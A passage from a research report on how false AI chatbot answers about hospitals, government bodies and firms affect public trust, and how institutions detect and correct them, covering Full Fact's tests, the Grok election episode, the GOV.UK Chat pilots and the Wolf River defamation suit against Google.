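Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage to itself. Suppose a reader thinks that SZ is right 95% of the time and social media 70% of the time, and that the quiz lowers these figures to 93% and 60%. She trusts SZ less than before, but its lead over social media has grown from 25 points to 33, so she has more reason to pay for it. (These percentages are again invented.)

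The same could happen to hospitals. A patient who learns that chatbots invent opening hours may trust everything she reads about hospitals a little less, and start calling the switchboard instead. But this depends on the warning being general, as it was in the quiz, which contained no false claim about SZ. A false report of an infection outbreak at one hospital gives people a reason to avoid that hospital and go to another.

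The readers were also unusual, since 94% subscribed to the paper and nearly all trusted it. Visits rose among heavy readers and did not change among light ones, so an institution that people barely know might lose trust without gaining any use. SZ had an interest in the result, and one of the researchers works there. But visits and cancellations are records of what people did, so they are stronger evidence than most of the survey answers discussed here.

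The change in attitudes may not have lasted. In a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, those who had taken the AI quiz were no more concerned about misinformation than the others. A larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, ended in October 2025. It involved about 150,000 subscribers of a German news outlet and could show whether the effect holds beyond readers who volunteer for a quiz.

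### How far doubt spreads

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested whether doubt about one text spreads to wider attitudes. In mid-2024 they showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The article looked like a BBC News page, and for half of the participants it ended with a sentence and an icon stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

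The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a 4-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in general. Given the large sample and the published figures, the label probably did not change either attitude by more than about a tenth of a point. Some participants may have missed the label, as most did in König and colleagues' experiment, which would have reduced all the measured effects.

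People who doubt a text therefore do not necessarily doubt everything connected with it. This is mildly reassuring for an institution that an AI answer describes. But the participants had no reason to think the article was wrong, only that a machine had written it. Wang and colleagues also suggest that support for a policy rests on stable political views, and an opinion about a clinic that someone has never visited is probably easier to change. The article had a BBC design, so the study could have tested whether the label hurt trust in the BBC, but the survey had no question about that.

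A mistake may also lower trust only in the person who made it. In the course-planning and ultrasound experiments described earlier, mistakes lowered trust in the human expert but hardly affected trust in the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports that among the 219 participants whose expert had AI support, trust in the two as a team did not fall significantly either. If this also holds for institutions, patients could lose trust in a receptionist and still trust the hospital. However, a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 219, and the researchers did not test whether trust fell significantly more for the expert than for the AI.

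### Hospitals, governments and firms

Research on outside assistants and trust is most developed in medicine, but it concerns trust in doctors rather than in hospitals. In the Chinese hospital trial, patients with access to a chatbot found communication less smooth, but Chen and colleagues found that they kept their appointments at about the same rate as other patients. Doctors seemed to find these patients better prepared and clearer about their symptoms, so a consultation that a patient remembers as awkward may have gone quite well from the doctor's point of view.

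In Ding and Wang's survey, people who thought highly of AI's explanations also tended to trust doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients have a fixed amount of trust and move it from doctors to chatbots. But the six main scales all correlated with one another, at between 0.44 and 0.63. Respondents answered every scale by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and some people agree with most statements, which would by itself produce correlations like these. The AI consultation and the visit to the doctor also did not have to concern the same illness, so the survey cannot show what happened when the AI and the doctor disagreed.

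*Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* contains the most worrying accounts, which come from an intensive care unit in Nantong, China. The doctors there describe patients with worsening heart failure whose families said a chatbot had attributed the symptoms to acid reflux or menopause. Other patients did go to a clinic but hid the chatbot's answer, took the doctor's quick judgment as dismissive and refused further tests. The doctors call these accounts unsystematic observations. They show how a false answer about an illness could make a patient lose trust in a clinician who never hears of the answer, but they don't show how often this happens.

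The evidence is more direct when doctors themselves use AI. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, a randomised survey experiment in the US, found that just mentioning a doctor's use of AI lowered trust in the doctor and the intention to seek help. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly refused to use AI. The result was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties. A hospital might therefore lose some trust by offering an AI assistant even if the assistant never makes a mistake, although the experiment tested diagnosis, which is very different from answering questions about parking.

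Many experiments, often large ones, have studied AI and trust in government, but they test the government's own systems. Together, Longoni and colleagues and Wuttke and colleagues make a good case that a public body's use of AI affects how much people trust it. There is almost no evidence on whether an outside assistant's false claim about a public body also affects that trust, beyond single remarks such as the complaint from the Department for Business and Trade's user research.

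*AI hallucinations in tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) comes closest to the situation in this report because it studied an outside assistant that invents things about businesses and places. In its first experiment, 1,004 people judged travel itineraries from ChatGPT, some of which contained hallucinations. People found those itineraries less accurate, and therefore less useful and trustworthy, which made them less willing to follow the advice. In the second experiment, with 241 people, willingness fell further when the error was obvious and the trip had gone badly.

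These experiments measured trust in the itinerary, not in the hotels or museums it named. The results suggest that people who notice an error trust the assistant's advice less, but a tourist could distrust the itinerary and still resent a hotel for lacking a pool that ChatGPT said it had. The experiments could have tested this by adding one question about the hotel.

There is more research on companies that chose to use AI. *Is Hallucination Not a Flaw?* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment with 398 people in which factual hallucinations in a brand's advertising images worsened attitudes to the brand, while imaginative ones improved them. Viewers seem to have objected more to false information than to AI's inventions in general. De Freitas reports that people tend to blame the AI first when it fails, but blame a company more if it has exaggerated what its AI can do.

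The evidence that outside assistants cause losses is mostly accusations. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, claims that Google's false AI answers drove customers away. Lost sales would not prove a loss of trust, because a customer who reads that a company is in legal trouble may go elsewhere as a precaution without having formed an opinion of it.

The evidence on outside assistants is therefore thinnest for governments, even though the evidence on institutions' own systems is strongest for them. The evidence for hospitals is only slightly better, because a patient can trust her doctor and still distrust the hospital that employs him. Researchers have tested assistants' accuracy most systematically on government guidance, so they know a good deal about how often those answers are wrong, but very little about how they affect trust.

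### Why national trust figures cannot settle the matter

If AI errors were damaging trust on a large scale, national surveys might show it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, regularly asks people how much they trust public institutions. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that trust in national governments fell between 2021 and 2023 and then held roughly steady until 2025. In the 2025 survey, on average, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had low or no trust.

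These figures don't rule out harm from AI, even though trust stopped falling just as chatbots became popular. Many other things happened in those years, including high inflation, wars and elections, and trust might have risen without AI errors. It would be just as easy to wrongly blame AI for lower trust in medicine. Trust in American doctors and hospitals fell sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, which began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

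National trends can also differ from the average. The Greek news site ot.gr (2026) reports that trust in Greece's government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, while the average across the surveyed countries rose from 39% to 40%. People in Greece and elsewhere can use the same chatbots, so a difference of this size more likely comes from national politics than from AI.

National surveys are also too imprecise to detect the effect. Suppose that in one year 5% of adults came to believe a false AI claim about their government, and that this made each of them 10 percentage points less likely to report trusting it. The national figure would fall by half a point, which rounding and sampling error could easily hide. In a country of 50 million adults, however, that would be 250,000 people who stopped trusting the government because of a false claim.

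Survey questions about trust in the national government are also poorly suited to measuring the effect of AI errors. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that people tend to trust the police, the courts, local government and the civil service significantly more than the national government. A false answer about a passport fee might lower trust in the passport office without changing opinions of the prime minister.

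### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct test would need to control who sees a false claim and who made it. Researchers could invent a hospital, then have participants read a short profile of it and rate their trust in its competence, honesty and goodwill. Each participant would then ask a chatbot whether the hospital had recently had an infection outbreak. The correct answer would be no. The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups.

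| Group | What participants see | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside chatbot correctly answers that there was no outbreak. | Baseline |
| 2 | An outside chatbot falsely reports an outbreak, and nothing contradicts it. | Believed error |
| 3 | The same false answer, followed by the hospital's denial. | Disputed error |
| 4 | The same false answer, followed by independent proof that the chatbot invented it. | Noticed error |
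| 5 | The hospital's own chatbot gives the false answer, and the hospital then corrects it. | The institution's own error |

Everyone would then rate the hospital again, along with the chatbot and a second hospital, and choose where to book an appointment. Comparing groups 2, 3 and 4 with group 1 would show how much each kind of error lowers trust in the hospital. Comparing groups 3 and 5 would show whether people treat an outside assistant's error differently from the hospital's own. Group 4 is the most interesting because its members know that the hospital did nothing wrong. In the Bayesian example, their trust should return to its starting level, so any remaining loss would be undeserved.

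A false claim that the hospital runs a Saturday clinic would suit the third and fourth groups but not the second, because people who never learned that it was false would probably think better of the hospital. The researchers would also have to tell the second group the truth before the participants left. A follow-up survey two weeks later could check whether trust had recovered and whether participants remembered who had made the claim.

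Such an experiment needs a large sample because the effects could be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people, or nearly 1,600 if *d* is 0.1. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating would roughly halve this to 800 per group, so five groups would need 4,000 people.

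That is feasible. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written articles and chatbot conversations could protect American voters against election misinformation. They surveyed 5,432 voters shortly before the 2024 election and 4,385 in a second wave the week after. If the hospital experiment lost a similar share of participants between waves, it would have to start with about 5,000 people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the smaller of the two estimates from the SZ experiment, would take four times as many.

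A drawback of using an invented hospital is that no participant has been treated there. One false claim will lower trust more in a hospital people know only from a short profile than in one that has treated them well for 20 years, so the experiment would probably overstate the damage to a familiar institution. Its estimate might be about right for a clinic that a patient has only just heard of.

Records from real hospitals could fill this gap. If an assistant starts making a false claim about one hospital but not about a similar one nearby, researchers could compare the two hospitals' bookings before the error, while it lasts and after the developer fixes it. They would need to know when the error began, which few institutions could tell them. A hospital could start tracking errors by asking the main assistants the same 20 questions every week and saving the answers.

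## How institutions correct false AI answers

A newspaper that prints the wrong opening hours for a hospital can publish a correction in the same place the next day. Nobody can correct a chatbot's answer this way, because the model generates a slightly different one for each person who asks. The hospital has no single text to correct and no list of readers to contact, and it often learns of an error only from a complaint.

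Answers also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliably correct. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them, and a few clearly contradicted their own earlier answers. States United Democracy Center also found that ChatGPT and Google's AI answered common voter questions inconsistently. So if a receptionist asks a chatbot about the Saturday eye clinic and gets the right answer, she can't conclude that the patient misread an earlier answer.

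### Finding out what assistants say

An institution that tests the main assistants should word each question in several ways and ask it many times. If a chatbot was inventing a clinic in three answers out of ten, nine correct answers in a row are good evidence that the error is gone, because an unchanged chatbot would give nine in a row only about 4% of the time. If it was inventing the clinic in one answer out of 50, the institution needs about 150 correct answers in a row for similar confidence.

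Few institutions seem to be correcting false AI answers yet. In *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026), designers at Britain's Department for Education wrote that they had not yet tested their services through AI systems, but expected such tests to become a normal part of checking a public service. In a comment on the post, Felix Cohen of the Chancery Lane Project, which works on climate and the law, described a method that others could copy. The project's lawyers write deliberately hard questions, and its staff use them to see whether changes to a page improve the AI answers.

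The Department for Business and Trade, whose abandoned web page was the source of Google's wrong charity fee, is buying software to do this on a larger scale. Di Tunno and Starr expect the software to track which of the department's pages AI answers cite and where false information appears. The department also counts visitors who arrive from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries, but that count leaves out people who accepted a wrong answer and never clicked. There may be many of them, since the Department for Education found that its pages were appearing more often in AI search while visits to them had levelled off or fallen.

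### Rewriting official pages

Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, argued that chatbots are "just another channel" for the trade department's information, and that the department should concentrate on the quality of its own pages because it controls those directly. This advice is sensible for errors that start with an official page, but it helps much less when a chatbot invents a clinic or quotation, which no official page contains.

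The trade department considered adding banners to its 150 abandoned pages to mark them as out of date. But participants in its user research had skipped over such banners, and an AI system might have used the pages anyway. The department decided instead to redirect readers elsewhere, in some cases to an archived copy at the National Archives. One reader of the department's blog asked whether AI companies can also collect text from the archived copies. If they can, the old fees could still appear in AI answers.

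The department plans to review the pages it keeps at least every six months and to show the date of the next review in a box on each page. Every participant so far has said the box makes them more likely to use and trust the page. The box could help in a dispute at a counter, because a visitor can see that the official page is current and that the chatbot's answer may not be.

Di Tunno gave one example of a rewritten page improving an AI answer. Copilot used to state that a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or better to be let out. After the department published a page listing the relevant rules, Copilot gave a more accurate answer, that the requirement depends on several factors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one question and one assistant, and Copilot's answer could have changed for another reason.

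A correct page can mislead when an assistant quotes only part of it. The Department for Education therefore wants every paragraph to be accurate and safe on its own. Suppose a hospital's page has the heading "From September" and, below it, the sentence "The eye clinic is open on Saturdays." If an assistant copies only that sentence in June, it will send patients to the clinic on days when it is closed. The hospital can avoid this by putting the date in the sentence, as in "From September, the eye clinic will open on Saturdays."

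The New Zealand Government's *Design content for AI and your users* gives similar advice, based on a pilot of a government AI assistant. It recommends clear headings, short sentences, lists, defined terms and one topic per page, with the most important information at the top. The guidance doesn't report how much any of these improved the assistant's answers. These practices also make pages easier for people to read, so they are useful even if they don't improve AI answers.

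An institution could also publish what it does not offer. If a hospital posts the line "We have no walk-in eye clinic" on its website, a search tool can find it when a patient asks about one. But the hospital can do this only for false claims it has already heard about.

Firms that sell web design or publicity offer plenty of advice on correcting false AI answers, and they have an interest in making the problem seem urgent and solvable. The web agency Numiko warns in *Do public bodies have a duty to ensure LLM answers are correct?* that blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, keeps a site's updates from reaching the models. It adds that Cloudflare, a large internet company, now blocks these crawlers by default for new sites. The warning is plausible for the same reason that opting out of Google's summaries could backfire on a hospital.

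*When an AI Tool Gets a Fact Wrong About a Client* (2026), from the public relations site Everything-PR, states that assistants with web search typically reflect a corrected source within days or a few weeks, while those relying on training can take months. The article gives no data for these times and carries an advertisement for a PR firm. The difference between search and training fits how the systems work, but an institution should not promise its patients a date.

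### Whether corrections reach the models

The best available test comes from Full Fact, which published its results in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked AI models about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. They wrote neutral questions of the kind a reader might ask and sent them to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini.

In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, mostly about fake or mislabelled pictures and videos. Some involved public bodies: Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely claimed that City of York Council had published statements about flag displays causing distress in the city, and another answer treated a fake council poster as official. The table shows what happened to some of the errors after Full Fact published its articles.

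| False claim in the first answer | Models that made it | After the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real. | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three corrected it. |
| A Green Party campaign video showed an election win. | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both corrected it. |
| A Manchester council lease notice showed early preparations for "Number 10 North". | Grok | Grok corrected it. |
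| An AI-generated image of Earth came from the Artemis II space mission. | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok corrected it, but both Gemini models repeated it. |
| An AI-generated video of a cost of living protest was real. | Grok | Grok repeated it. |
| Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had lost its "moral compass". | Grok | Grok corrected it, then denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York. |

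Full Fact's list has 33 entries from before publication and 6 from after. Five of the six repeat an earlier error, and the other is Grok's new mistake about Mamdani. At least one model therefore repeated about 15% of the 33 earlier errors. The true share could be higher, because Full Fact doesn't state how many of the 33 it tested again.

Full Fact's test probably makes fact-checks look more effective than they are. A model that gives a wrong answer half the time has an even chance of being right on the next attempt, even if nobody has published a correction. Full Fact had no comparison group of uncorrected false claims, so it can't show how many answers would have improved anyway. Several of the corrected answers cited its articles, which is the best evidence that the articles made a difference.

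Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers instead of the products the public uses. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. These are reasonable grounds for questioning the number of errors. Google also reported that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But it ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered before the fact-checks appeared.

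Full Fact's articles are also close to an ideal correction, because each one repeats a particular false claim, explains why it is false and appears on a specialist fact-checking site. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 at judging claims, and that a step-by-step reasoning mode added just 0.06. It found that the key was giving the models carefully selected evidence. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

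So models can correct themselves when somebody has published a clear refutation, and well-known propaganda attracts many refutations. When a model invents a clinic at a local hospital, there is no refutation unless the hospital writes one. The poor performance of search summaries is also a problem for institutions, because more people read those summaries than use chatbots.

### How election officials got Grok changed

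An institution can also contact the developer directly. On 21 July 2024, Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential election. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social media platform X, that said the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states. All nine could still change the candidates on their ballots. Somebody who believed Grok and later saw a new Democratic candidate on the ballot might have suspected election officials of breaking the rules.

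Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a notice to verify its answers. But screenshots of the false list reached millions of people, according to a letter to Musk published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Grok repeated the claim until 31 July, and the chief election officials of five of the nine states signed the letter on 5 August. They wanted X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association, and noted that OpenAI had already set up ChatGPT to do this.

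The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024) reports that X told the office on 21 August that Grok would now direct people to Vote.gov, a federal site. The officials thanked X but complained that X had taken ten days to correct the false deadlines after learning of them.

X had already corrected the deadlines five days before the letter, but the letter got it to add the link. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, reports that Grok displayed the link and then answered the question as before, so a voter could still read a wrong answer underneath. If voters check the link as often as participants in Ding and colleagues' study checked citations, about one in ten will do so. Fernando also notes that the change did not address the fake images of candidates that people were making with Grok.

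A link to an official site also doesn't make a chatbot more accurate in general. Nearly two years later, Forum AI tested Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the chatbots' election answers contained at least one factual error.

The officials had advantages that most institutions lack. They held public office in five states, the false claim they reported was easy to disprove, and the approaching presidential election interested the press. The BBC had similar influence when it complained to Apple about false headlines. A two-doctor practice can click the thumbs-down button under a wrong answer, but it will probably never learn whether anyone at the company read its report. Hospitals might do better to report errors jointly through an association, as the election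 officials' association did in its agreement with OpenAI.

### What a correction does to a belief

Fixing the model helps people who ask later, but those who have already read the false answer still need a correction. Psychologists have found that corrections rarely work completely. People continue to use a false claim in their reasoning after they have read, and often accepted, that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*.

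In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Many people still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation for the fire.

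A hospital that only denies having an eye clinic leaves the same kind of gap, because the patient still doesn't know why her phone showed one. She may conclude that the hospital is turning people away. The hospital can give her a better explanation by telling her that chatbots sometimes invent services and that this one invented the eye clinic.

In 2020 the communication researchers Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies, with 6,527 participants, of how false claims continue to influence people after being corrected. Corrections removed most of that influence, but not quite all. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, people had encountered it several times, or the correction came late. A false answer about a hospital can easily meet all three conditions, since it may cite the hospital's own site, reappear in a search summary and go uncorrected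 for weeks.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. A patient might therefore be more convinced if the chatbot withdrew its claim than if a receptionist denied it. The receptionist can't count on the chatbot doing so, but the finding gives the institution another reason to press the developer for a fix.

Institutions usually use public notices to reach many people at once, but they may worry that a notice will spread the false claim to people who had never heard it. The psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, published in 2020. After a week, people who had first heard a false claim in a correction did not believe it more than people who had never heard it. A hospital can therefore repeat the false claim in its notice with little fear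 of doing harm.

Another weakness of notices is that few people read them. The woman on the bus to the eye clinic had no reason to visit the hospital's news page first. A notice about one false claim is worth writing when several people have raised that claim. A general notice, like the ICRC's about invented references, suits an archive whose staff encounter a different invented document every week.

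Staff at the counter reach fewer people, but they reach the ones who need the correction. They could learn to handle the eye clinic case in a few minutes. The receptionist asks to see the answer, checks that the hospital really has no such clinic and shows the visitor the official list. She explains that chatbots invent things and tells the woman where she can have her eye examined that day. Then she notes the question, the assistant and the date so that a colleague can report the error. Researchers don't seem to have tested this training, but each step follows from the findings on corrections or from ordinary good service. The receptionist needs to check because the chatbot may be right, and wrongly denying that a new service exists teaches the visitor to trust the chatbot next time.

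### Whether "the AI was wrong" sounds like an excuse

W. Timothy Coombs, a researcher in crisis communication, built on Weiner's work on how people explain bad outcomes. His theory is that what an organisation should say when something goes wrong depends on how much responsibility people will assign to it. If it could have prevented the harm, it should apologise and compensate the victims. If it is itself a victim, for example of a false rumour, it can deny the story. In every case it should first tell people how to protect themselves, which at the eye clinic means telling them where to go with a sore eye.

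A false claim invented by an outside assistant is much like a rumour, so the theory supports a plain denial, provided the denial is true. In an experiment published in 2016 by Coombs, Sherry Holladay and An-Sofie Claeys, denying responsibility for a crisis did more damage than other responses if the company later turned out to be responsible.

The trade department could easily have made this mistake by saying "Google got it wrong" about the charity fee. A journalist could then have found the old figure on the department's own abandoned page. An accurate statement would have been "The fee is £100 online. An old page of ours gave the wrong amount, and we have removed it." An institution should therefore find out where an error came from before it publicly blames an AI.

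People also have good reason to be wary of this defence, because it can work for the guilty. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians gained support when they falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation, but not when the scandal was on video. If the public accepts such claims too readily, dishonest institutions will use "the AI was wrong" to escape blame for their own mistakes, and honest ones will find it harder to convince people who have seen through the excuse before.

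Nobody seems to have tested how people react when a hospital uses these words. Their effect probably depends on what the listener knows. Many people don't realise that AI tools make things up, and to them the explanation may itself sound invented. "The AI" could also mean either ChatGPT or the hospital's own assistant, and blaming its own assistant would repeat Air Canada's defence. The statement should be more convincing and easier to check if the hospital names the product and shows proof, such as the official list next to the chatbot's answer.

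### GOV.UK Chat

An institution can also compete with outside assistants by offering its own. The largest attempt in Britain is GOV.UK Chat, built by the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team that runs the GOV.UK website. It draws its answers only from GOV.UK guidance and links to the pages it used.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes two public pilots over 18 months. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK app over four weeks. People made 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. The current version runs on Anthropic's Claude models, but GDS can switch to new ones. That flexibility is useful, since a researcher at the Open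 Data Institute warned governments against long contracts with whichever supplier is briefly ahead, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

GDS reports that its assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the remaining 10% were partly right. GDS also says its assistant is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but doesn't give their scores.

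In the first pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because the question was ambiguous, so GDS had it ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an answer with something wrong or missing, and 12 get no answer.

The satisfaction figures are much less reliable. GDS reports that 73% of users in the app pilot found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages seem to come from a survey with 45 responses, so either could easily be off by 13 points. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied in tests with faster answers. GDS chose accuracy over speed, which seems right for a government, although users see Google's summary sooner.

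The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If all of those questions were within the chatbot's scope and it performed as it did in the pilot, about 1,300 of the answers had something wrong or missing.

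#### Errors that remained

LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot gave a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would be due. In fact, the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver can owe tax on money they never received.

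Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". But the limit is £35,000 of *total* taxable income, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent could be over it. The answer later suggested checking this, but that helps only people who read that far. LITRG thought the accuracy on tax was below 90%, though its sample was much smaller than GDS's.

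The Times found a similar omission, according to *The model is not the service*, a paper by the consultancy Public Sector Network. A tester asked how a £1,000 rise from £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare. GOV.UK Chat reportedly answered that the person would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. That conclusion may have been right, since the limit applies only to adjusted income over £100,000. But a parent who didn't know about the limit could lose the support by earning one more pound. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, defended the chatbot as "much more accurate than the human context".

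The consultancy replies that the two are hard to compare. A human adviser can ask about other income, look up a case or pass it to a specialist. GDS's accuracy score measures only the answer, and doesn't show whether the 10% of answers that are flawed concern trivial details or serious matters such as a visa. GDS is working on a way to hand users over to staff, which would help with both problems.

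#### Control and responsibility

The government controls the answers GOV.UK Chat gives, unlike those from outside assistants, but it can no longer blame someone else when they are wrong. A search engine leaves citizens to read the pages and decide what applies to them, whereas a chatbot does this for them on the government's behalf. The consultancy argues that linking to the original guidance doesn't change this, because the chatbot has already selected the information and presented a conclusion. Government control can also make people suspicious, as it did when America.gov refused to answer some political questions. GOV.UK Chat is less likely to raise such suspicion because it sticks to guidance on taxes, benefits and similar topics.

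The government has described GOV.UK Chat in ways that are hard to reconcile. In its press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, it promised "clear, reliable answers". On the same day, the Government Digital Service (GDS) listed as a safeguard that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental. If De Freitas is right that people blame a company more when it has exaggerated what its AI can do, the press release was the riskiest of the three descriptions. The warnings in the app are more honest, but citizens may reasonably question the value of a government answer they have to check themselves.

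GOV.UK Chat also can't yet replace answers from outside assistants. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at launch, around 1% of British adults, and that they have to opt in to the chatbot. GDS cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that 75% of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes. Most people who want to know how much it costs to register a charity will still ask Google. The government therefore has to maintain its pages for outside assistants as well as its own, and an outdated page could lead both to give false answers.

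LITRG reminds readers that they remain responsible for getting their taxes right, even if the government's chatbot misleads them. It advises them to screenshot the chatbot's answers.

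## Who is legally answerable for an assistant's false claims

An institution that runs its own assistant is usually legally responsible for the assistant's false claims, as Air Canada was. When an outside assistant makes a false claim about an institution, the institution can try to sue the developer, usually for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

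### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes another version, in which the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". Google's AI therefore seems to have described the invented case as both settled and ongoing.

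The AI Overview linked to several sources, but the company alleges in its complaint that none of them contained the claim. When executives typed the company's name into the search box, Google also suggested searches about a settlement. According to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, they tried Google's tools for correcting errors without success and sued in March 2025.

*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recounts one of the individual losses described in the complaint. A customer asked about the supposed lawsuit on 5 March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. If the complaint is accurate, the false claim caused a measurable loss that a direct denial did not prevent.

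In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June it estimated damages at $110 million to $210 million. These are the company's own figures, and even the lowest equals about 165 contracts of $150,000. The company also lost less than the full price of each contract, because it didn't have to buy or install the panels.

For its first ten months, the case was mostly about which court should hear it. Google wanted to move it from state to federal court, which large companies often prefer. It had 30 days to do so after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. Google learned this from the letter on 14 March but filed its notice on 9 June, 87 days later. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, which do not appear to have decided yet whether Google defamed the company.

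### What the company has to prove

The wording of the test varies among American states, but a company in Wolf River's position must generally prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about it, that someone else received the statement, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

#### A damaging statement of fact

Many of the errors that trouble institutions are not defamatory, because a statement is defamatory only if it would make people think less of its subject. An invented infection outbreak at a hospital would meet that test, but an invented Saturday eye clinic would not, however many patients it sends to the wrong place, because it makes the hospital sound better than it is. The wrong charity fee and the made-up archive references would probably not meet it either.

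Disclaimers can defeat a defamation suit even when the false statement is plainly damaging. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, without a trial. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, explains that the court thought no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer for fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and that the document was newer than its training data. AEI, an American think tank, points out that OpenAI's terms of use also tell people to check ChatGPT's answers.

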